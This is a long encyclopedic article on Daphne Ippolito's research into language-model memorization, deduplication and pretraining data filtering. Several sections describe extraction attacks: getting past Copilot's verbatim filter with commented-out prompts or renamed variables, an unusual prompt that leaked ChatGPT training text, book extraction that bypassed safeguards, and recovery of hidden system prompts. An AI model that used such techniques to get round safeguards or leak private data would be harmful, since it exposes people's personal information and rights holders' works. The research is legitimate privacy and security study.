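# Daphne Ippolito on memorization, training data and pretraining poisoning

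## Daphne Ippolito's career and her measurements of memorization

Daphne Ippolito is a computer scientist who studies how a language model's training text affects what the model can do, what it can leak and what outsiders can make it do. She is an assistant professor in the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. She took her doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania under Chris Callison-Burch and Douglas Eck of Google Research. By 2021, while still a student, she had started part-time as a research scientist at Google Brain, according to a biographical note of that year, MIT's *Daphne Ippolito*. An undated profile in her own words, Schmidt Sciences' *Daphne Ippolito*, also lists a current post as senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, where she has worked on the PaLM and Gemma language models. The profile dates her PhD to 2022, but the title page of her dissertation,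 *Understanding the Limitations of Using Large Language Models for Text Generation*, gives 2021. The dissertation's publication list runs into 2022, so she probably finished the text after the date on its title page.

Her early research dealt with the text that models produce. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a decoding strategy is the rule for picking one. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) tested whether university students and a trained classifier could tell human writing from passages that OpenAI's GPT-2 had written under three such rules. One rule, top-k sampling, allowed only the 40 likeliest words at each step. This avoided the odd word choices that reveal machine-written text, and the students were right only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.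 The classifier reached 88% because it detected that the text overused common words, whereas people noticed errors of meaning. These results are dated, since GPT-2 is many generations old. A later project, *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), collected more than 40,000 annotations through a game in which players read a passage sentence by sentence and guess where the writing switches from human to machine. Ippolito also compared decoding strategies, worked on models that can fill a gap in the middle of a story as well as continue it, and helped build Wordcraft, an editor in which writers draft stories with a model's help.

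Memorization complicated this work. In her dissertation, Ippolito reported that GPT-3, given the first sentence of a Harry Potter book, would produce the book's first several paragraphs. She asked whether a detector should label such output human-written or machine-generated, and pointed out that people who use a tool like Wordcraft expect its suggestions to be new.

### Training and the definition of extraction

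A model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over billions to trillions of tokens and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that it gets better at predicting each token from those before it. In post-training, they use example conversations and human ratings to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The pretraining objective does not distinguish between learning English and memorizing one page of English, since both improve the predictions. Post-training does not reliably make memorized text inaccessible, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes attacks that recovered training text from ChatGPT.

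To measure memorization, Ippolito and her co-authors adopted a pass-or-fail test from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The test applies to a passage *s* that directly follows a string *p* of *k* tokens in the training data. The passage is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, prompted with *p*, outputs exactly *s* under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

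Suppose the training data contain the line "My phone number is 555-6789" and, for simplicity, that each word is one token. The first four words are *p* and the number is *s*. If the model continues "My phone number is" with 555-6789, the number is extractable with four tokens of context. If it gets one digit wrong, the number is not extractable with that context, although a longer prompt that included the preceding sentence might still make the model produce it.

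Only someone who holds the training data can run this test, so it is closer to a worst case than to a realistic attack. These studies built on the attack in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2 just by querying it.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Web text contains a lot of repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four standard datasets for duplicates: C4 (360 million web pages), RealNews (31 million news articles), the One Billion Word benchmark (30 million sentences of news commentary) and the English part of Wiki-40B (2.9 million Wikipedia pages). Katherine Lee and Ippolito were equal lead authors, and Ippolito ran the search for near-duplicates.

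Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the team used two shortcuts. To find exact repeats, they joined a whole dataset into one string and sorted all its suffixes alphabetically. Sorting puts suffixes that start with the same text next to each other, as happens with "ana" and "anana" among the suffixes of "banana". Two copies of an advertisement in a web corpus also end up side by side, so a single pass down the sorted list finds every repeat. When two documents shared a run of 50 tokens or more, the team cut it from one of them.

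To find pages that differ only in a name or a date, the team used a looser comparison called MinHash, which estimates from short fingerprints the share *s* of five-token sequences that two documents have in common. With their settings, the chance that the method flags a pair is 1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. This is 99.5% at *s* = 0.8 and about 0.04% at *s* = 0.5, so the method sharply separates near-copies from documents that merely overlap. Each match then had to pass a second check on how many edits it would take to turn one document into the other.

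C4 and RealNews had already been through simpler deduplication, but near-copies still made up 3% of the pages in C4 and almost 14% of the articles in RealNews. One 61-word sentence of wedding advertising appeared 61,036 times in C4. Much of the other repeated text came from templates in which only the place, product or date changed.

The team then trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version, and generated 100,000 unprompted samples from each. They counted a token as memorized if it was part of a 50-token sequence that appears word for word in the training data.

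| Training data | Memorized tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The "ten times" in the paper's abstract is thus a round figure for reductions between sixfold and fourteenfold. Training on the cleaned datasets did not reduce general predictive accuracy, and on some test sets it improved it. When the team prompted the original model with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training passage, it came close to the true continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on cleaned data copied much less, but they too reproduced passages from duplicated pages more often than passages from unique ones.

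Lee and colleagues acknowledged that a leaked phone number, a stock phrase and a famous quotation all count equally in their measurements. They also did not look for harm from deduplication, though they suggested two possible kinds. A model that has to answer questions without looking anything up needs to memorize, and deduplication may remove the line that credits a source. Developers still adopted the practice quickly. By the time of *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), every publicly known larger model except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either had deduplicated training data or had too little documentation to tell. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) treats deduplication as an ordinary step in preparing data.

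The 2021 study compared datasets at one model size, whereas Carlini and colleagues, again including Ippolito, compared models of different sizes. They used GPT-Neo, a family of four models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters whose training set, the 825-gigabyte Pile, is public. Testing every passage in it would have taken over 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they drew samples. A uniform sample would contain almost no heavily repeated text, so for the main experiments they grouped passages by number of copies, from a couple up to about 900, and took 1,000 from each group at each length from 50 to 500 tokens. The model received all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and had to supply those 50, roughly 25 words, without a mistake.

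The extractable share rose by 19 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters, or about six points with every doubling, and the four models fit this trend almost perfectly. Because a stronger model also completes more text that it has never seen, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on a different set of web pages. The GPT-2 model closest in size to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, compared with 40% for GPT-Neo. A gap that wide would be hard to explain without memorization.

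Extraction also rose logarithmically with the number of times a passage was repeated in the training data. Models seldom reproduced passages with only a few copies, but they did reproduce some, so deduplication lowers the risk without removing it. Prompt length mattered just as much. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the sampled passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Memorized text can therefore go undetected until a prompt includes enough of what preceded it. This hampers attackers, who rarely have the preceding page, and equally hampers auditors who want to know what a model has stored.

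The team deliberately overweighted repeated text in this sample, so these percentages don't measure the share of the Pile that the models memorized. In a uniform sample, with 950 tokens of prompt, the largest model completed 7% of passages, the smallest 4% and the GPT-2 control 2%. The team concluded from these results that the 6-billion-parameter model can reproduce at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 cannot.

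OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile, showed similar but much weaker trends. Its 66-billion-parameter version had memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much a particular model will leak. Careful curation or a different mix of text could explain the difference, but the team could not tell which without OPT's training set. They also re-examined the C4 models of 2021. Removing exact repeats had cut the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but it had not helped for passages with more than 400 copies, presumably because the filter missed enough variants.

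### Memorized or merely common

A software licence that appears on ten thousand pages passes the extraction test easily, and nobody's privacy suffers. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted a measure that would ignore such text and pick out what a model could have learned from one document only. They defined the counterfactual memorization of a document *x* as a difference between two averages:

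mem(*x*) = (accuracy on *x* of models that trained on *x*) − (accuracy on *x* of models that did not)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in *x* that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. If models average 80% accuracy on a news report when they have trained on it and 35% when they have not, the report's score is 0.45. A templated stock-market notice might get 95% and 93%, for a score of 0.02, because models can learn its wording from hundreds of similar notices whether or not this one is in their training data.

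To estimate the averages, the team trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of some two million documents, so any given document was present for about 100 models and absent for about 300. Unusual material such as text in capitals, tables and passages in several languages scored highest, followed by reports of particular events and then templates. Among documents that had near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Repetition therefore moves the two measures in opposite directions. Deduplication reduces the repetition of text that extraction tests catch most often, but it does not protect a private detail that occurs once in an unusual document.

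The method is impractical for frontier models because it would require training one 400 times, and Carlini and colleagues rejected the counterfactual definition for their own study for this reason. The models were also small and were trained on their data 60 times over, far more than is usual in pretraining, and this repetition encourages memorization. The definition has lasted nonetheless, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it alongside a new measure.

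Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), a team that did not include Ippolito, used data compression to measure memorization in *How much do language models memorize?* A model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits, so they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model alone and 50 once the trained model is also available, the trained model holds 150 bits of what they call unintended memorization. They count whatever the reference model can already predict as generalization. Unlike the extraction test, this method gives a quantity for every passage, and it needs only two models instead of the hundreds used for the counterfactual score.

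To measure the most a model can memorize, they trained small models on random token sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, though this is a long extrapolation from networks of at most 20 million parameters. One model of that size was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes, roughly two thousand times as much.

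Using perfectly deduplicated 64-token snippets of real text, Morris and colleagues found that extraction rates fell as the dataset grew, until the models completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen. They attribute all the remaining successes to generalization. Differences in the data can reconcile this finding with the GPT-Neo results, where the control model fell far behind. The Pile contains many repeats, and the GPT-Neo sample was weighted toward them. Morris and colleagues also reported averages, which can be near zero even if a few strange documents, like those that scored highest in the counterfactual study, can still be extracted.

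### What fades, and what counts as a fact

Pretraining takes months, and a document used in the first week may leave little trace in the final model. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, including Ippolito, 2022) defines an example as forgotten if, a given number of training steps after the model last trained on it, a privacy attack on that example succeeds no more often than a chosen rate.

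For language models they planted canaries, strings of random tokens that no model could guess, in the training of a 110-million-parameter model on deduplicated C4. Each canary appeared between 1 and 100 times within a single batch, and then never again. The attacker holds a list of candidate strings and ranks them by how well the model predicts each one. The measure of success is exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true canary)

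With 16,384 candidates, a canary in first place has an exposure of 14, and one in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, which is no better than guessing. The planted canaries reached about 2 and fell back to 1 within 10,000 steps. Exposure fell further in a speech-recognition model, from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after the canaries disappeared from training, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. Examples repeated more often started with higher exposure, and it fell more slowly.

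The team traced the fading to randomness in the order of training data. In a small test, an attacker who knew the exact order and could replay the training run still identified examples from early in training with 97% accuracy. For other attackers, the text a model was trained on last is the most exposed, which matters to a company that ends training on customer records. The evidence for language models is thin, though, because it comes from one small model and random strings, whereas a real secret would sit inside ordinary prose. Jagielski and colleagues also acknowledge that a failed attack cannot prove the information is gone.

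All of these measures concern wording or the traces of single examples. But a user who asks why cats see well in the dark needs the model to have learned the fact, whatever the wording. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), with Ippolito as last author, introduces a dataset for studying how models memorize text and how they learn facts. Because nobody can count how often a real fact appears in a model's training data, the team had GPT-4o invent events, expand each into a structured sheet of names and details, and write about them in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, social media feeds and corporate documents. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events, and the team set aside those that a model could answer without the documents.

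They then continued training several Llama and Gemma models on batches that were 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. At 50% fiction, the models just memorized the documents. The models soon reproduced the structured sheets almost perfectly, but these sheets improved their scores the least on multiple-choice questions about the contents. Varied documents about the same events taught the facts better, so the conditions that favour verbatim copying differ from those that favour usable knowledge.

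This finding is harder to interpret because scores rose almost as much on questions about events the team had kept out of training as on questions about events the models had read about. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not separate the effect of learning facts from that of learning the style of the invented material. They suspect that GPT-4o reused more across its supposedly separate events than they had intended.

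## Why blocking verbatim copies does not stop models from leaking training text

The extraction test in these studies counts only exact copies. A developer can use the same test as a defence by blocking any output that matches the training data. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an optional filter of this kind, which withheld suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter and showed what still got through. The paper's contributions note credits Ippolito with the idea for the filter and Carlini with identifying its weaknesses.

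### How the filter works and what gets past it

The method, MemFree decoding, checks each token the model proposes by looking it up together with the nine tokens before it. If this ten-token sequence occurs in the training data, the software sets the proposed token's probability to zero, and the model picks another. Rejecting a whole answer and generating a new one would be simpler, but this fails when the model assigns such a high probability to a memorized passage that it produces the same text every time.

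To make lookups fast, the team stored the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but sometimes returns a false match, in this case about 1% of the time. They kept only sequences that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, so the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes instead of the 40.5 needed to store every sequence.

The filter stopped almost all exact copying. It cut the number of test passages that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reproduced exactly from more than 12,000 to four, and those four were too rare in the training data to be in the filter.

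The opening of *Pride and Prejudice* shows the weakness. Suppose that each word is one token and that punctuation doesn't count. A model that has memorized the sentence writes "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single", and the filter blocks the tenth word, "man". The model picks "gentleman" and carries on for nine more words until the filter blocks "want", so it picks "need":

> It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single gentleman in possession of a good fortune, must be in need of a wife.

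No run of ten words matches Austen's text, yet 21 of the 23 words are hers.

The team counted such near-copies using BLEU, a score from machine translation research that runs from 0 to 1. It combines the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the original. After reading examples, they chose to treat anything above 0.75 as memorized. The altered Austen sentence scores 0.752, just enough to count. By this standard, unfiltered GPT-Neo models had memorized up to twice as many passages as the test for exact copies had found. The filter made outputs less similar to the originals, especially where the model would otherwise have copied closely, but the average score stayed around 0.6 at every model size. Most outputs needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens to pass the filter.

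Copilot's filter failed in similar ways. With blocking switched on, Copilot would not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, but it supplied the whole function when the team put a comment symbol in front of each line of the prompt or gave the variables French names. Sometimes the prompt did not need to be changed, because the model's small errors in capitals or spacing were enough to avoid a match. Ippolito ran related tests on GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had no such filter, to see whether they would continue a memorized text in an altered style. The newer of two GPT-3 versions continued 30 of 42 open-source licences when prompted with their original wording, and 13 when the prompt was entirely in capitals.

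An exact-match filter is still worth having because it stops long word-for-word copying and can protect a secret that one wrong character would make useless, such as an encryption key. But this protection depends on the settings. The 1.6-gigabyte version leaves out rare sequences, so it would normally miss a private key, and a phone number may be shorter than ten tokens.

A looser filter would catch more near-copies, but it would also block more legitimate text. The ten-token filter already blocks the quick brown fox sentence and the full titles of some laws. When the team ran the reference answers of standard benchmarks through it, 89% of the summaries of US bills contained at least one blocked sequence, although only 3% of the sequences in those summaries were blocked. The filter affected non-English text more because GPT-Neo's vocabulary splits foreign words into many tokens, so ten tokens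 may cover only a few words. A filter based on similarity would also have to distinguish disguised copies from independent statements of the same facts. The team warned that their 0.75 similarity threshold could produce many false positives, and they described verbatim filters as necessary but not sufficient.

### Extraction from ChatGPT

Chat training can make a model look safer than it is, much as a verbatim filter can. OpenAI keeps its training dataset secret, so for *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Ippolito and nine co-authors needed another way to recognize training text. They merged four public training datasets into nine terabytes of web text and indexed it with the sorted suffixes they had used for deduplication. They counted an output as memorized if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with this collection. Apart from direct quotations,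 news articles written after the datasets were compiled never shared more than 25 tokens with them, so a chance match of 50 is very unlikely. The method still misses a good deal of memorized text. When the team also searched for 494 outputs on Google by hand, they found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their own collection.

Under ordinary prompting, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT seemed to leak almost nothing. Only 0.02% of its tokens belonged to a match, compared with 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. The team then found an unusual prompt that disrupted the chatbot's normal behaviour, and with $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training text, the longest over 4,000 characters.

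Of the 15,000 outputs checked for personal data, 16.9% contained memorized details such as email addresses and phone numbers. These outputs were produced under attack, so the rate is little guide to how often ordinary conversations leak such details. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, writes that almost all the text the attack recovered from ChatGPT was boilerplate that appears in many places online. He considers this irrelevant to privacy, because a model trained on hospital records would presumably leak them in the same way.

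The team also gave the chat model the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already leaked. It completed 3.5% of them correctly, whereas the sibling model completed 75%. The team concluded that chat training had hidden the memorized text without removing it, and that the standard extraction test can therefore badly underestimate what a finished chatbot has memorized. A developer can run the test on the version of the model from before chat training, but outsiders usually can't access that version.

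The team reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. In the acknowledgements, they thank the company for working with them to mitigate it.

Ippolito also co-organized a training data extraction challenge, in which entrants competed to recover memorized text from a language model. With Yiming Zhang, she showed that users can often recover the hidden system prompts developers write to instruct a chatbot. She co-wrote *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, which examines whether models trained to be harmless remain so when an attacker designs the input.

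### Copying when nobody is attacking

OpenAI has publicly said that attacks like these are unrepresentative. When the *New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement, the company replied in January 2024 that the newspaper's examples were misuse and "not typical or allowed user activity" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). It also said it was making its models more resistant to such attacks.

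In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando, Ippolito and colleagues measured how much models copy when answering ordinary requests. They gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models 3,696 prompts for essays, stories, tutorials, reviews and other tasks. For each answer, they calculated the percentage of characters that were part of a passage of at least 50 characters found verbatim in ten terabytes of web text. The averages ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing.

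For comparison, the team collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. The median human text had no overlap, while the medians for models were as high as 7.5%. Human film reviews were an exception, with an average overlap above 7%. The team found that 122 of the 135 reviews with the most overlap were plagiarized, mainly from older reviews on the same site.

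Fifty characters is only about ten words, so these averages count stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", along with copied text. Two other results are better evidence of memorization. Overlap was almost twice as high in news articles about events before the models' knowledge cutoff as in articles about later events. A few answers also contained much longer matches, including 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, although only about one answer in 10,000 had a match of 1,000 characters or more. Telling the models to avoid existing text cut the average for Llama from about 16% to 6%, but strings of 600 to 700 characters still appeared. On this evidence, OpenAI was right that long copying is rare in normal use, but it can happen without an adversary.

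Later work supports the caution about short matches. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a match proves memorization only if the model produces training text more readily than comparable text it never trained on. They tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia entries from before and after its cutoff. It completed ten-token endings from the newer entries about 24% as often as those from the older ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length came from the text being predictable. At 50 tokens, this error almost disappears. They also reject the opposite inference, which they find in Morris and colleagues' work, that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can reproduce text they never saw.

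How often a model leaks training text depends heavily on the input. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked the outputs of three models against their complete training data, using the 50-token standard. When the prompts were everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained a match that long. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, the share rose to between 9.0% and 13.6%. With no prompt, it ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, and most of the matching text was licences, code and templates. None of the models had been post-trained, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the figures to chatbots.

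Tests for memorized personal data need an extra check, because a model can sometimes infer the answer from the prompt. Given the name Maria Jensen, it may guess the address maria.jensen@gmail.com without ever having seen it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, and measured how much of each email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt. When the largest model completed an email address correctly, the longest stretch shared with the prompt covered 90% of the address on average, compared with 50% when it failed. For many of the phone numbers it got right, the prompt contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax line. Once the team excluded prompts with strong cues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

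This is a serious objection to studies that count every correct email address as a leak. It is weaker against the ChatGPT result, because the prompt in that attack named nobody and the team confirmed the details in web text. Luo and colleagues also asked their models for lists of addresses and phone numbers with no cues, and fewer than 1% of the results were real. But they asked directly and tested smaller models with no chat training to circumvent, so their low rates do not rule out leaks from larger models under a stronger attack.

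### Does a model contain the works it can reproduce?

Lawyers on both sides of copyright suits now cite this research. Ippolito took part in an early attempt to bring machine learning and law together, the Generative AI and Law (GenLaw) workshop of July 2023. She, A. Feder Cooper, Katherine Lee and James Grimmelmann contributed equally to the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, and the four also wrote a series of explainers on the subject. The report calls for a vocabulary shared by both professions, a clear account of how generative AI differs from other software, and a taxonomy of the legal issues. It combines the results of roundtable discussions. According to the accompanying blog post, the contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim, so the report is not evidence of Ippolito's own view of copyright. She was not an organizer of the *2nd Workshop on Generative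 AI and Law (GenLaw ’24)*.

Carlini thinks the papers he wrote with Ippolito and others support only one conclusion for a copyright case, that models sometimes output training data. The studies looked for private information instead of creative work, used prompts meant to bring out the worst case, and reported minimum amounts of memorization. He objects, for example, to lawyers who cite the 600 passages recovered from GPT-2 as the total it had memorized, since the team had checked only 1,800 candidates by hand. He also agrees with a court that gave little weight to the study of model size in a suit over Copilot, because the study did not concern the plaintiffs' code.

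Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a work from a model, the model itself is a "copy" under US copyright law. On their account, the copying happens during training, and prompting only reveals it. They take no position on whether such a copy infringes, which depends on other doctrines such as fair use.

A model that has memorized an article reproduces it far more readily than a similar article from outside its training data. The comparison with unseen text that Cooper and colleagues propose can therefore help show whether the copied text comes from the model or from the prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen attributed the copying to the prompt. He mocked the *Times*'s argument by saying that a toothpick also contains the day's lead article, if you measure it in just the right way and translate the result. The analogy fails because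 Cowen's method of measuring would have to supply the whole article, and it could equally well supply an article that nobody ever wrote.

The opposing view is harder to maintain when a short prompt yields a book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, on models that newer ones have since replaced. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best runs recovered these shares of the text in long, nearly verbatim stretches:

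| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to bypass safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank their overall risk. *Harry Potter* is also an unusually favourable case for extraction. The team mostly chose books that an earlier study had found another model had heavily memorized, yet most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Still, the results show that a commercial model can store nearly all of a novel, and that safeguards do not reliably stop the model from reproducing it.

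The finding provides a kind of evidence that was missing from earlier US copyright cases. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the two US courts that had ruled by January 2026 found that training can be fair use, and both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' outputs. A German court had ruled that memorized text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but that decision was then under appeal. The effort needed to extract text may also matter in court, and here it ranged from a plain request to thousands of attempts.

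Some memorized text may never appear in a model's output. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage from a book could have a probability of little more than 10⁻²⁷ and still be distinguishable from comparable unseen text. No realistic number of queries would produce it. A court that looks only at outputs would never encounter such passages, but one that looks for copies inside the model would have to decide whether they count.

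## What filtering pretraining data gains and loses

Besides deduplicating training data, developers filter it based on its content, on the assumption that cleaner data makes a better and safer model. In 2023 there was little public evidence for this, since developers seldom explained why they chose a filter or what effect it had. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested several of these choices in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Ippolito was the project's primary advisor, and she also wrote code and ran many of the experiments.

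### Twenty-eight models that differ only in their data

Finished models from different developers differ in design and length of training as well as in data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the data. The team therefore pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters and the same design and settings, and changed one property of the data at a time: its age, the strictness of a filter, or the mix of sources. For most tests, they then fine-tuned every model, or trained it further, on the same examples of a task. Any systematic difference in scores should come from the pretraining data. The pretraining text came from C4 and the Pile, which the team first deduplicated with the 2021 method.

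Two classifiers scored each document. The quality classifier, which Google had used for PaLM, estimates how closely a document resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, based only on which words it contains. Its scores run from 0 for high quality to 1 for low. Jigsaw's Perspective API, the toxicity classifier, learned from online comments that people had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. A score near 1 means a text is very likely toxic. The team set a threshold and dropped every document above it. For example, a forum post with a quality score of 0.92 would be removed at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.95. The team also tried inverse filters, which remove the highest-quality or least toxic documents.

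Neither score matches what a careful reader would mean by its name. Books scored among the highest in the Pile for quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual content. Biomedical papers and computer code scored low on quality, so a strict quality filter can discard useful specialist text.

To study the effect of the data's age, the team rebuilt C4 from web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested the resulting models on news, tweets and scientific papers sorted by year. Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test data. Fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test data did not eliminate the loss. In one test, the models had to name the publication that an article from 2016 came from, after fine-tuning on other articles from 2016. The model with pretraining data up to 2016 got 89.6% right, and the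 other three got between 84.8% and 87.6%. Models with newer pretraining data also did worse on older material, but by less. A one-year gap between the fine-tuning data and the test data lowered scores much more, by 2.8 points, so the age of the pretraining data has a lasting but modest effect.

Quality filtering improved question answering even though it discarded text. Removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4 raised scores by 2.5% on average, and a model trained on less than half of C4 still beat the unfiltered one by 0.7%. With the lightest filter, scores on academic and biomedical questions rose most, by about 6%, although the classifier ranks text from those fields low. Scores on questions about books fell at every threshold, by up to 6.7%, although the classifier ranks books high. The team found this perplexing and concluded that developers need more than one measure of quality. Quality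 filtering also raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. Removing the highest-quality documents raised it by about as much, which suggests that the filter's preference for book-like prose is not the cause.

To compare sources, the team divided the Pile into nine groups and left out one at a time. Question-answering scores fell by 4.8% without general web pages, which make up 27% of the Pile, and by 2.7% without books, which make up only 7%. The average score barely changed without code and rose slightly without academic papers. Variety often mattered more than relevance. Scores on academic questions fell by 5.9% without the general web pages but rose by 2.2% without the academic papers. Biomedicine was an exception, since leaving out the PubMed articles lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%. The team advised developers to collect more books and more varied web text, even though these sources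 contributed most to toxic output.

Toxicity filtering produced the clearest trade-off. The team measured toxic output by having each model continue thousands of prompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They measured recognition by fine-tuning the models to detect offensive or hateful text in three datasets. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
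|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Recognition fell by less than 2% until the strictest setting. At that setting, most of the loss came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers, while scores on the other two datasets fell by less than two points. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that question answering might have suffered only because the filtered datasets were smaller. The inverse filter is evidence against this explanation, since it removed 8% of the text and scores rose. The same classifier, Perspective, chose which documents to remove and judged what the models wrote, so the figures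 for toxic output measure how well a model avoids text that Perspective flags.

### What the trade-off implies for safety

A model that has rarely encountered abuse in training is less likely to write it but worse at recognizing it, which matters because online platforms use language models to moderate posts. The eleven-author team recommended that developers prioritize recognition during pretraining and curb toxic output afterwards. That advice depends on whether later training can curb the output, which their experiments did not test.

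Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that step in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus a share of 4chan posts that increased from model to model. 4chan is an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. As in the *Pretrainer's Guide*, more toxic data made the models better at detecting toxicity and, up to a 4chan share of 20%, made their writing more toxic.

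The team then applied several remedies. The main one, steering, uses simple classifiers that separate toxic from harmless text based on the model's internal activity. As the model writes, steering shifts that activity in the harmless direction. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on one of the team's two sets of prompts.

| Remedy | Trained on C4 only | With 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
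| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues attribute the result to a network having to represent more concepts than it can keep separate. A rare concept therefore overlaps with unrelated ones, and suppressing it damages them too. With more toxic examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly, so an intervention can target it more precisely. Under strong steering, an automated attack drew harmful text from the model trained with 4chan data on 38.5% of 200 prompts, compared with 46% for the model trained only on C4. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both.

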